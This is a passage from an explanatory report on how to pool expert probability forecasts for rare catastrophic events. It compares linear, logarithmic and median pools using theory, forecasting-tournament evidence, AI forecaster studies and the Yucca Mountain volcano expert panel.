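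With a small panel, the logarithmic pool is also a little too low as a probability, even if the model is correct. The panel's pool is typically off by a factor of about 2.4 in either direction. A risk 2.4 times higher than 0.14% raises the average more than a risk 2.4 times lower reduces it, so someone with no other information should use about 0.2%.

The researcher Jaime Sevilla recommends the logarithmic pool as a default and would keep it for experts who give an all-things-considered view. But he accepts that averaging probabilities is right when experts reason from mutually exclusive assumptions. A real panel may well include both kinds of expert.

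### A minority may be wildly wrong

If errors follow a bell curve, enormous ones almost never happen, so the mean shifts a long way towards an outlying answer. Suppose instead that large errors are more common, with a probability that falls exponentially with their size. The best estimate then minimises $\sum_i |\ell_i - \ell|$, the total distance to the answers. Raising the estimate slightly moves it closer to every answer above it and farther from every answer below it by the same amount, so the total is smallest at the median, where equal numbers of answers lie on each side.

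A *contamination* model makes a weaker assumption, that most of the answers are sound and an unknown minority could be anything. As long as fewer than half the answers are bad, the median of an odd-sized panel stays within the range of the sound ones. In the table's panel of a hundred, eighty experts are sound. Their answers are log-normal with a median of 0.1%, and the central 90% span a factor of 100.

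| The other twenty experts say | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much the same as the eighty | 0.27% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.40% | 0.16% |
| One in a billion | 0.21% | 0.006% | 0.06% |

Even the median moves by a factor of 1.6 in either direction, because all twenty bad answers are on the same side.

*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) studies a harsher version in which some experts try to mislead. When the loss is the absolute error, the best rule is a truncated mean, which is a trimmed linear pool. That result holds for yes-or-no reports and a limited share of adversaries, and the paper reports negative results for broader settings. All these methods also discard an outlier who is right, like the person who looked up the virus.

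### The pool closest to the experts

Some defences need no account of why the experts disagree. One approach is to look for the pool that is closest to all of them. A standard measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which for a yes-or-no event is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p$ to $q$ is zero when the two are equal, and it generally changes if they swap places, so the direction affects which pool minimises it. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that the linear pool minimises the average divergence from the experts to the pool, and the logarithmic pool minimises the average divergence from the pool to the experts.

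Both are easy to check for one event. The only terms in the average of $D(p_i \,\|\, q)$ that involve $q$ are $-\bar{p}\ln q - (1-\bar{p})\ln(1-q)$, where $\bar{p}$ is the mean of the experts' probabilities, and their sum is smallest at $q = \bar{p}$, the linear pool. The derivative of the average of $D(q \,\|\, p_i)$ with respect to $q$ is the log-odds of $q$ minus the mean of the experts' log-odds, so it is zero when $q$ is the logarithmic pool.

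The first direction uses the experts' beliefs to evaluate the pool, and the second does the reverse. Elkin and Pettigrew suggest minimising distance when a group's members must be able to accept the probability ascribed to them, as when a court asks what a company's executives believed. But they consider squared distance, which leads to the linear pool, just as legitimate as a form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that leads to the logarithmic pool, so their argument doesn't favour either rule.

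They give a more decisive argument for linear pooling. If the group's probabilities are not a weighted average of its members', then there is another set of probabilities that every member expects to be more accurate. For a single yes-or-no event, avoiding this only requires the pool to lie between the lowest and highest answers, which all three rules do. With more outcomes, the requirement excludes logarithmic pools that no weighted average could match, but that isn't always a good reason to reject them. In the example of the monster under one of three beds, each of the two experts had all but ruled out a different bed. Both would expect the linear pool to be more accurate than a logarithmic pool that puts 94.6% on the third bed, even though their combined evidence points to that bed.

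### Scoring rules

A *proper scoring rule* rewards forecasts so that forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. The two most common are the quadratic or Brier score, based on squared error, and the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, found that each score has its own matching pool.

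Each scoring rule has a matching pool. An expert's reward under the rule depends on whether the event happens, and the pool is the forecast for which the difference between the two rewards equals the experts' average difference. Under the quadratic score, the difference rises in a straight line with the probability, so the matching pool is linear. Under the logarithmic score, the difference is the log-odds, so the matching pool is logarithmic. The choice of score is partly a judgement about which differences between forecasts matter. The logarithmic score treats 1% and 0.1% as very different forecasts, while the quadratic score treats them as nearly the same.

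Neyman and Roughgarden prove that the matching pool gives the largest guaranteed improvement over trusting an expert chosen at random, and that this improvement is the same whichever outcome occurs. The table shows its size for the five-expert panel under the logarithmic score.

| Rule | Gain over a random expert if the catastrophe happens | Gain if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.33 | 0.00003 |
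| Logarithmic | 0.0039 | 0.0039 |
| Median | −1.02 | 0.0048 |

The logarithmic pool has the best worst case, but only by a tiny margin, and it gives up a gain of 1.33 to get it. The guarantee doesn't account for how bad each outcome would be, so someone who mainly wants to avoid being surprised by a catastrophe could choose the linear pool based on the same table.

The linear and logarithmic pools never score below the experts' average score here, and Razafindralambo and colleagues show that this holds for any panel. They study *generalised means*, which raise each probability to a power $r$, average the results, take the $r$-th root and normalise. The linear pool has $r = 1$, and the logarithmic pool is the limit as $r$ approaches 0. Every mean with $r$ from 0 to 1 scores at least as well as the experts' average, whatever the outcome, and no other $r$ guarantees this. Negative powers fail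 when the experts disagree strongly, as do powers above 1 when they agree. In tests on groups of image and text classifiers, the best $r$ was close to the range from 0 to 1. For the five-expert panel, $r = 0.5$ gives 0.29%, but any value from 0.14% to 0.52% has the same guarantee.

### Does an extreme answer mean strong evidence?

Much of the dispute over whether to use the linear or logarithmic pool is about very low probabilities. Sevilla gives the example of an outsider who puts an event at 10% and an insider with privileged information who thinks it very unlikely. Sevilla argues that the pooled probability should move appreciably if the insider says 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. The logarithmic pool falls from 1.04% to 0.33%, while the linear pool stays at about 5%. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) similarly argues that more extreme forecasters usually have more information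 and that simple averaging does badly near 0 and 1.

Mennen replied that the example assumes the insider knows more, and that organisers who know this should give the insider more weight whichever rule they use. Sevilla thought the argument worked just as well for two equally knowledgeable experts, since it still seems wrong to throw away the information in the lower number.

A low probability need not reflect strong evidence. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts forecast the next 20 flips of a coin. The first treats every sequence as equally likely and gives each a probability of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. The second gives 10% to one particular sequence. The first expert's number is far more extreme, although only the second expert claims special knowledge. For that sequence, the linear pool is 5% and the logarithmic pool is 0.03%.

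As with extremizing, the relevant measure is an answer's distance from the starting point, not its closeness to zero. On the five-expert panel, E's 2% could reflect unusual evidence while A's 0.02% reflects none.

A simulation by another of Mennen's readers shows a setting where experts who give more extreme answers tend to be better informed. The probability of an event starts at 50% and changes randomly until the event is settled. Each expert sees the probability at one random moment and reports it, without knowing how late that moment was. The latest report is the best one to use, but nobody knows which it is. Later values tend to be further from 50%, so it helps to give extreme answers more influence. Averaging the log-odds beat averaging the probabilities across a wide range of settings, and its advantage grew as the process became more volatile.

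Mennen first objected that these experts were overconfident, then withdrew the objection and accepted the example. The starting point still matters, because if the process began at 0.1%, an expert who answered 2% may have looked at it late, and the logarithmic pool would give that answer less influence than the linear pool does.

### Tiny numbers from models

The philosopher Toby Ord has a more practical objection to taking low answers at face value. Scientists often model a situation, calculate a probability such as $10^{-12}$ and report it as the probability of the event, without allowing for errors in the model. If $s$ is the probability that the argument is sound, the full calculation is

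$$P(\text{event}) = s \times P(\text{event if sound}) + (1-s) \times P(\text{event if flawed}).$$

When the first term is tiny, the second makes up nearly all of the total. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which Ord wrote with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, applies this reasoning to the safety of particle physics experiments. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ in a talk on the risks of the Large Hadron Collider. It cites research that found flawed statistics in one in ten articles in two leading journals, and suggests allowing for a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 that the safety assessment is wrong.

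Suppose the chance of a flaw is 1 in 100, and a flaw would make the risk of disaster 1 in a million. Allowing for this raises the expert's estimate from $10^{-40}$ to about $10^{-8}$. If a second expert says 1%, the correction leaves the linear pool at 0.5% but raises the logarithmic pool from $10^{-21}$ to $10^{-5}$. The logarithmic pool therefore depends heavily on whether experts have allowed for their own mistakes, and organisers who use it should ask experts to make this allowance before pooling their estimates.

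Some forecasters think the problem is rare in practice, because good forecasters wouldn't give such extreme probabilities without decisive evidence. Ord agrees that an answer of $10^{-12}$ from a humble and well-calibrated expert would be very informative, but thinks panels seldom consist of such experts.

### Pooling in place of sharing evidence

In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart (2023) ask whether pooling can recover what experts would conclude if they shared their evidence. The experts start from the same probabilities, privately learn different facts, and then announce their new probabilities for every possible state of the world. Baccelli and Stewart show that logarithmic pooling of those announcements can give exactly what Bayes' rule gives for all the facts together. Linear pooling can do this only in trivial cases.

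Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* illustrates this with two coin tosses. You see that the first landed heads, and a colleague sees that the second landed tails, so heads-then-tails is the only possibility left. Logarithmic pooling gives it a probability of 100%, because it gives zero to any sequence that either of you has ruled out. With the example's starting probabilities, linear pooling gives it only a third. It also gives a third to heads-then-heads, which your colleague has ruled out, and a third to tails-then-tails, which you have ruled out.

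Pettigrew and Weisberg nonetheless think this is limited support, because other formulas with the same veto, such as a pool based on the harmonic mean, do equally well. Also, experts who announce a probability for every possible sequence have in effect revealed what they saw, so it would be easier to ask them what they saw.

Their own defence concerns experts who announce probabilities for hypotheses, such as how biased the coin is. Suppose one expert sees 70 heads in 100 flips and the other sees 30 heads in a separate 100. If they started from the same view of the bias, their logarithmic pool is the view they would each hold after seeing 50 heads in 100 flips. This has the right proportion of heads but reflects only half as many flips as they saw between them. The linear pool has two humps, one near 30% and one near 70%, even though the combined evidence points to 50%. Multiplicative pooling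 counts all the evidence, but it counts the same flips again each time the experts repeat the pooling.

The linear pool does much better if the experts report only the probability that the next flip will land heads. Their answers are close to 70% and 30%, and the average is close to 50%, which is what all 200 flips suggest. Linear pooling is therefore also justified when experts have watched separate samples of equal size from the same process. If one expert sees 1 failure in 10,000 trials and the other sees 100 in another 10,000, the overall rate is 0.505%, which is exactly the linear pool of the two rates, while the logarithmic pool is 0.1%. But chance would almost never produce such different samples from the same process. Experts who differ by a factor of a hundred are probably watching different processes, so this justification is weaker when estimates are far apart, which is when the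 choice of rule matters most.

Elkin and Pettigrew also discuss an argument against using linear pooling to form your own opinion. Suppose you would adopt either expert's probability if you heard only that one, and the average if you heard both. No coherent set of beliefs allows this unless you are certain that the experts will agree. If you have heard only the first expert's answer, $x$, your expected final view must equal $x$, so you must expect the second expert to say $x$ on average. The same holds if you hear the second expert first, and two quantities can each be the best prediction of the other only if they are certain to be equal. Other pooling formulas have the same problem. The mixture model avoids it because someone who thinks that only one expert is right wouldn't fully trust either of them alone.

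### Three cards

Ord devised an example in which all these rules give the wrong answer. A dealer shuffles a jack, a queen and a king and gives one each to A, B and C. The highest card wins. A and B look at their own cards, and each privately reports a 50% chance that C will win. Either would have reported zero if they held the king, so C must have it and is certain to win.

All three rules return 50%, and so does extremizing. But if A and B had given the same two forecasts for the toss of a fair coin, 50% would have been correct. The right answer therefore depends on more than the two forecasts, so no formula that uses only those numbers is right in every case.

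The cards are unusual because B's answer, once A's is known, reduces expected squared error three times as much as A's did alone. Experts' information more often overlaps, so each new expert adds less. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) examines whether it helps to assume this. Under a simple version of the assumption, trusting one of $k$ experts at random captures at least $1/k$ of the improvement available from all their information, and no rule can guarantee more. The proof of this limit splits a secret among the experts so that nobody learns anything until enough of them combine their parts. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* shows that under a stronger version of the assumption, averaging beats trusting a random expert, and extremizing away from a known prior does better still.

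### Guarantees for the worst case

*Robust aggregation* means choosing the rule with the smallest worst-case loss across the ways the experts' information could be arranged. The loss, called *regret*, is the rule's squared error minus that of someone who knows how the experts got their information. In *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) find that, for two experts, the best rule by this standard depends on what the rule-maker may assume.

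If the experts' evidence is independent once we know whether the event will happen, a formula that combines their log-odds keeps the regret below 0.0226, and no rule can get below about 0.0225. If one expert knows everything the other knows, the lowest possible regret is again about 0.0225. If their information can be related in any way, the regret can reach 0.25, and no rule does better than always answering 50%.

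These results give some support to working in log-odds, but they have little bearing on rare events. If the right probability lies within the five-expert panel's range of 0.02% to 2%, any answer in that range has an extra squared error of at most 0.0004. That is less than a fiftieth of the regret that the best rules allow, so a rule could have an excellent guarantee and still misstate the probability of a catastrophe by a factor of a hundred.

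Organisers could also try to learn the right rule from experience. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) studies an aggregator who faces a new set of forecasts every day. The paper's learning method depends on each day's forecasts being independent draws from one fixed distribution. Without an assumption of this kind, no method can guarantee that its average regret will shrink towards zero. Weather forecasts may nearly meet that condition, but a panel that answers one question about an unprecedented event leaves the organisers with no series of forecasts to learn from.

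## Which rule has forecast better, and does the record reach rare events?

On ordinary questions about politics and current affairs, the logarithmic pool has usually been a little more accurate than the median, and the median a little more accurate than the linear pool. But few of these questions concerned events as unlikely as a catastrophe.

### Scoring a forecast

Researchers mostly use two measures of accuracy. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast $p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

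$$\text{Brier score} = (p-y)^2.$$

The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better, as with the Brier score. Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69. Someone who says 90% and is wrong gets 0.81 and 2.30. The Brier score can't go above 1, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit, and a forecast of 0% for an event that happens scores infinity.

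Average Brier scores from different studies are hard to compare. Some authors add the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles the score. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, also point out that the average depends on how predictable the events were, which is unrelated to skill. A comparison between rules is meaningful only if they are scored on the same questions.

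The two scores treat the five-expert panel very differently.

| Pool | Brier, catastrophe | Brier, no catastrophe | Logarithmic, catastrophe | Logarithmic, no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0.52% | 0.990 | 0.00003 | 5.3 | 0.005 |
| Logarithmic, 0.14% | 0.997 | 0.000002 | 6.6 | 0.001 |
| Median, 0.05% | 0.999 | 0.0000003 | 7.6 | 0.0005 |

If the catastrophe happens, all three pools get almost the same very poor Brier score. The logarithmic score separates them, so it is the better measure for rare events, but most of the studies below rely on the Brier score.

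### Tests on human forecasters

The most cited evidence for the logarithmic pool is *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), which used forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The logarithmic pool had a better Brier score than the linear and median pools. Extremizing the logarithmic pool, which moves its probability further from 50%, improved the score again.

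An analyst who writes as Simon M ran a larger test on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Half of the questions had at least 78 forecasters. The table shows the scores with equal weights and with more weight on people who had recently updated their forecasts.

| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Logarithmic, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts favoured | Logarithmic, recent forecasts favoured |
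|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median pool | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Linear pool | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized with exponent 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.430 | 0.115 | 0.386 |

The three ordinary rules rank in the same order in every column, but the choice of weights mattered more than the choice of rule. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the logarithmic pool's Brier score by 0.014, while the best and worst of the three rules differed by 0.008.

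Extremizing hardly changed the Brier score and made the logarithmic score worse, contrary to the earlier result. Simon M attributes this to Metaculus forecasters becoming less underconfident after about 2020, which left less for extremizing to correct.

The geometric mean of the raw probabilities, without normalising, did slightly better than any of these rules with equal weights. Its Brier score was 0.128. It isn't coherent, since its probabilities for an event and its opposite don't add up to one. It always gives a lower probability than the proper logarithmic pool, which may have helped because Metaculus forecasters tended to overestimate the chance of "yes". The advantage disappeared when Jaime Sevilla reran the test later. Such rankings can depend on the habits of one group of forecasters, so a difference of a few thousandths is weak evidence about a different group.

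Other tests found less difference between the rules. In 1978 David Seaver had 11 groups of four people answer 100 trivia questions, and the linear and logarithmic pools performed about equally well. The individual probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, where the two pools seldom differ much.

Hanea and colleagues compared the simple average, the median, the average of the log-odds and many weighted averages on three datasets. One contained forecasts of whether 25 findings from social and behavioural science would replicate. The other two came from a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence, and the larger covered 304 events. The weighted averages gave more weight to experts who showed signs of good judgement, such as giving narrow uncertainty ranges, offering a wide variety of reasons or being willing to change their minds after discussion. Most methods performed very similarly, but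 most beat the simple average and the median.

Turner et al. (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, report a much bigger gain from correcting each person's forecasts for habitual over- or underconfidence and then averaging the log-odds. This method improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging and did better on 86% of the problems. These results combine the effects of the correction and the pooling rule, and the correction requires past forecasts with known outcomes.

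### Why averages are too cautious

The ranking in the Metaculus table fits Baron and colleagues' point in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that random error pulls mainly the linear pool towards 50%. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes the same effect in individual forecasts. Estimates can't go below zero, so errors around a very low probability are mostly upward, and people overestimate it. Forecasters' caution about what they don't know affects all three pools, so the difference between the mean and the median can in principle help to show how much of the pull towards 50% comes from random error and how much from caution.

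Forecasts are *calibrated* if events happen as often as the forecasts imply, so that about a fifth of the events given a 20% chance happen. Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting also showed in 2010 that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated, unless the forecasts are always identical to each other.

A short calculation for two forecasters shows why. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be their calibrated forecasts, $q$ the average of the two, and $E$ the mean over many questions. On the questions where the first forecaster says 20%, $y$ averages 20%, and likewise for every other forecast, so $E[y p_1] = E[p_1^2]$. The same holds for the second forecaster. If $q$ were calibrated too, $E[yq]$ would equal $E[q^2]$. Instead,

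$$E[yq] - E[q^2] = \tfrac{1}{4}E\big[(p_1-p_2)^2\big].$$

The right-hand side is zero only if the two never disagree, and it grows as they disagree more. Because it is positive, outcomes vary more than the pooled probability does. Events generally happen more often than the pool implies when the pooled probability is high, and less often when it is low.

"High" and "low" here are relative to the *base rate*, the overall frequency of these events, not to 50%. If catastrophes of this kind happen in 0.01% of years and calibrated experts average 0.52%, this argument is a reason to raise the pooled probability, while the argument from random error is a reason to lower it.

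Corrections fitted to ordinary questions can also give absurd results for very small probabilities. Hanea and colleagues adjusted the simple average with an S-shaped curve, choosing the steepness that gave the best results on questions with known answers. The curve for the replication data turns an average of 30% into 6%, and would turn the panel's 0.52% into less than 1 in 5 trillion. Nobody has suggested using it on probabilities that small, but an organiser couldn't tell from the replication data alone that it would be unsuitable.

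### Pools of AI forecasts

AI models can easily answer thousands of questions, which makes larger tests possible. An early study, *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, pooled forecasts from 12 language models with the median and compared them with those of 925 people on 31 questions. The two crowds were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy. GPT-4 and Claude 2 improved by 17% to 28% when given the median human forecast, but a simple average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate. This favours averaging over asking a model to revise its own answer, but doesn't show which kind of average to use.

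Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, asked 12 models each question five times and scored both the mean and the median of the five answers. The mean had the better Brier score for eight models and the median for three, with one tie. No gap was larger than 0.007, and the standard errors were around 0.01. Repeated answers from one model probably don't often differ by orders of magnitude, so this is a weak test of how the two rules compare when forecasts do.

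The largest recent comparison is *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (September 2026). It formed 1,121 pairs from 70 AI forecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding questions about real events. It then checked whether each pair's pooled forecast had a better Brier score than both of its members, and whether it matched the best single model in the same comparison group, which was never one of the pair.

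| Rule | Pool at least as good as both members | Pool at least as good as the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | 66% | 6% |
| Logarithmic, equal weights | 61% | 5% |
| Linear, learned weights | 96% | 28% |
| Log-odds, learned weights | 91% | 7% |

With equal weights, the linear pool forecast slightly better, the opposite of the Metaculus result. Learning the weights from a separate set of questions made far more difference, and with learned weights the linear pool was clearly better.

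The learned weights didn't have to sum to one, which probably explains part of that win. In a stricter version of the test, the weights of the best linear pairs summed to between 0.66 and 0.79, so two models that both forecast 60% would get a pooled forecast of 40% to 48%. This corrects for models that give "yes" too high a probability. Log-odds weights can't make the same correction, because when they sum to less than one they pull every forecast towards 50%. The paper also tested whether correcting single models would do just as well, and found that this couldn't generally account for the gains.

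Known outcomes also mattered in the broadest test of pooling methods so far. König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues (2026), in *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms*, had 129 research teams submit methods for combining forecasts by 1,182 people on economics, politics, climate and sport. The share of methods that beat the mean and median varied by subject and was highest in politics and climate. Of the features the researchers expected to make a method accurate, only the use of earlier outcomes consistently did, and only in those two subjects. The teams were also overconfident about their own methods.

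### Forecasts that stop at 1%

Simon M's analysis used a scale from 1% to 99% in steps of one percentage point. On that scale, experts A, B, C and D would all have to say 1%, and E would say 2%. The linear pool would be 1.20%, the logarithmic pool 1.15% and the median 1%. The scale would therefore remove the experts' hundredfold disagreement and nearly all the difference between the rules.

A finer scale would help, but very few questions on such sites are about events with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Competitive forecasters also have little reason to distinguish such small probabilities. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of automated forecasting, recommends capping extreme forecasts, which is good advice for a tournament where one confident mistake can ruin a score. On a catastrophe panel, a cap would have the same effect as the Metaculus scale.

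### How many questions would settle it?

Suppose someone had many questions on which the linear pool is 0.52% and the logarithmic pool is 0.14%, and wanted to know which figure is right. Each question that resolves "no" multiplies the odds in favour of the lower figure by 1.0039, while each that resolves "yes" multiplies the odds in favour of the higher figure by 3.8.

The average change in the logarithm of these odds is the expected gap between the two logarithmic scores, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again. If 0.52% is right, the gap per question is

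$$0.00524 \ln\frac{0.00524}{0.00139} + 0.99476 \ln\frac{0.99476}{0.99861} \approx 0.0031.$$

If 0.14% is right, the gap is 0.0020 per question. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes a total gap of $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. Dividing this by the gap per question gives roughly 1,000 questions in the first case and 1,500 in the second.

| Pools to tell apart | Questions needed if the higher is right | Questions needed if the lower is right |
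|---|---|---|
| Linear (0.52%) and median (0.05%) | 400 | 840 |
| Linear (0.52%) and logarithmic (0.14%) | 960 | 1,480 |
| Logarithmic (0.14%) and median (0.05%) | 5,700 | 8,000 |

The evidence would reach 20 to 1 on average at these numbers of questions, but chance would often delay it. About 2,300 questions would give at least a 95% chance of choosing correctly between 0.52% and 0.14%, whichever is true. The test would be to count the events and choose 0.52% if there were seven or more, and 0.14% otherwise.

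For comparison, distinguishing the three hurricane models' pools of 35% and 31% would take about 700 similar questions. A fourfold difference in a tiny risk is therefore somewhat harder to detect than a difference of four percentage points in the middle of the scale, where questions are plentiful. The comparison looks even more hopeless under the Brier score, because the expected scores for 0.52% and 0.14% differ by only 0.000015 per question, less than 1/500 of the gap between the linear and logarithmic pools on Metaculus.

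A shorter test is also biased towards the lowest pool. With 100 such questions, there is a 59% chance that no event occurs even if the linear pool is right. In that case the lowest pool scores best and the linear pool worst, by either measure. It would take about 775 questions without an event to give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of 0.14%.

The questions must also be independent, which is hard to arrange. For example, one unexpected advance in AI could change the answers to all of twenty questions about different kinds of AI-enabled attack in the same year.

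### How well do people judge rare events?

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how one mistake can affect forecasts on several related questions. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's account of the results so far, 169 specialists and superforecasters took part, and 38 of the 172 questions have resolved. Those 38 include three questions about language model benchmarks and one about when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave the actual outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the questions were independent, those probabilities would put the chance of all four outcomes at about 1 in 32,000. It is much more likely that the superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress in general, which made all four forecasts too low. The specialists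 also underestimated it, but by less, giving the Olympiad outcome 8.6%.

The tournament's organisers pooled answers by taking the median, which was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters. But individuals failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen, and a formula that gives such events no chance scores well as long as none of them occurs.

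Outside tournaments, psychologists have mostly found that people exaggerate small probabilities. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* cites ample experimental and field evidence that estimates of probability and frequency are oversensitive to rare events. People also overweight unlikely outcomes when they make a single decision from a description, but tend to underweight them when they decide from personal experience. Members of the public can also give very different survey answers depending on whether they are asked for a probability or for odds.

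If a whole panel exaggerates, every pool will be too high, and the rule that gives the lowest figure will look best because its downward bias offsets the panel's error. On the Olympiad question the forecasts were too low, so organisers can't assume that experts on AI exaggerate.

They also cannot use short-term accuracy to decide whom to believe, because in the tournament it had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that forecasting tournaments are a poor fit for such risks, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Hanea and colleagues note that, even for ordinary events, scoring experts reliably on yes-or-no probabilities takes far more test questions than scoring them on measurable quantities, and organisers often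 leave such questions out to avoid tiring the experts.

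## How have nuclear regulators pooled experts who disagreed widely?

US nuclear regulators have mostly used the mean, which for a panel of experts is the linear pool. They twice switched to a median, once for radiation doses and once for earthquakes, because a few very high figures dominated the mean. Both times they later returned to the mean.

### Ten experts on a volcano

The US Department of Energy planned to bury spent reactor fuel at Yucca Mountain, a ridge in the Nevada desert. A small volcano erupted about 20 kilometres to the south some 80,000 years ago, so the department needed an estimate of how often magma might reach the buried waste.

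*Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Coppersmith and Perman, 1996) describes how ten experts estimated the yearly frequency of magma entering the repository over the next 10,000 years, whether or not it also reached the surface. The experts attended workshops, visited nearby volcanoes, explained their reasoning in interviews and could revise it after feedback.

Each expert answered with a *logic tree*, a diagram that forks at every uncertain point, such as how many million years of volcanic history to count. The expert gave each branch at a fork a probability. Each path through the tree leads to one frequency, weighted by the product of the probabilities along the path. Together, the weighted frequencies form the expert's probability distribution.

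The table gives the ten distributions in units of one in a billion per year.

| Expert | Mean | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Duffield | 1.6 | 0.087 to 4.3 |
| McBirney | 4.3 | 0.69 to 18 |
| Walker | 5.8 | 0.97 to 15 |
| Kuntz | 9.9 | 0.32 to 31 |
| Crowe | 11 | 0.74 to 35 |
| Carlson | 14 | 1.0 to 45 |
| Sheridan | 18 | 2.9 to 47 |
| Fisher | 18 | 3.4 to 41 |
| Hackett | 30 | 5.6 to 78 |
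| Thompson | 33 | 7.2 to 74 |
| Equal-weight pool | 15 | 0.54 to 49 |

The highest mean is about 20 times the lowest because the experts made different geological assumptions. Duffield relied heavily on the most recent past and expected new volcanoes to stay within Crater Flat, a neighbouring basin. Thompson allowed for as many undiscovered volcanic events as known ones. Hackett's highest figures came from including the last five million years, which put the repository inside an active zone.

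The mean of an expert's distribution is that expert's probability that magma will reach the waste in any one year. An expert who gives equal chances to frequencies of 1 and 19 should assign the event a probability of 10, in the same units. Comparisons of pooling rules for a yes-or-no event should therefore use the means.

### One in 100 million a year

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the radiation standards for the site, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a repository meets them. EPA's final rule, *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), allows the safety case to leave out "very unlikely" events, those with a yearly probability below 1 in 100 million (10 in the units of the table). The 2001 version set the same limit, expressed as 1 chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years, which EPA had carried over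 from its older standards for nuclear waste in general.

Four of the ten experts were below the line and six were above it.

| Panel | Linear pool | Median pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten experts | 14.6 | 12.5 | 10.7 |
| Without Thompson | 12.5 | 11 | 9.4 |
| Without Duffield | 16.0 | 14 | 13.2 |
| With an eleventh expert at 1,000 | 104 | 14 | 16.2 |
| With an eleventh expert at 0.54 | 13.3 | 11 | 8.2 |

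With the full panel, all three rules give a result above the threshold of 10, which keeps the volcano in the safety case, though the logarithmic pool exceeds it by only 7%. The ten experts' estimates differ by up to a factor of twenty, but the linear pool is only 1.4 times the logarithmic one. Leaving out either Thompson or Hackett would have put the logarithmic pool below the threshold, while the linear pool would have stayed above it with any eight of the ten experts.

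The two hypothetical experts added in the table are given real estimates. EPA reports that estimates by various investigators ranged from 0.54 to 1,000 in these units, a factor of nearly 2,000. Adding an expert from the bottom of that range would have changed the result under the logarithmic rule, and adding one from the top would have multiplied the linear pool by seven.

The figure of 1,000 may not be worth including in any pool of estimates, because the geological record counts against it. NRC's *Evaluating Igneous Activity at Yucca Mountain* (2008) quotes an analysis by Coleman and colleagues, who calculated that such a rate would have produced 40 to 96 volcanoes in the region in the last million years. Geologists know of only eight in the last 1.8 million. Where such a check is possible, it is a much better way to handle an extreme estimate than choosing a formula that happens to reduce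 its influence.

EPA rejected a limit a hundred times lower, which some commenters wanted because the rule now covered a million years instead of 10,000. EPA replied that nobody can sensibly estimate a probability of 1 in 10 billion a year when the planet is 4.6 billion years old and the rocks used for the estimate are only about 10 million years old. Every panel expert's estimate would have been above the lower limit, so the choice of pooling rule wouldn't have mattered.

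Others saw no need for a cut-off, since the safety case already weights each event's radiation dose by its probability. EPA thought that having none would invite endless speculation about remote possibilities. For pooling, though, the commenters' approach has the advantage that a small change in the estimate has only a small effect. Replacing an estimate of 11 with one of 9 lowers the volcano's weighted dose by about a fifth if there is no cut-off, but can remove the volcano from the analysis if the cut-off is 10.

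### Averaging distributions or averaging quantiles

The 1996 study averaged the ten whole distributions with equal weights, rather than pooling ten single numbers. This had been the aim from the start, and the organisers judged that the way they ran the panel justified it.

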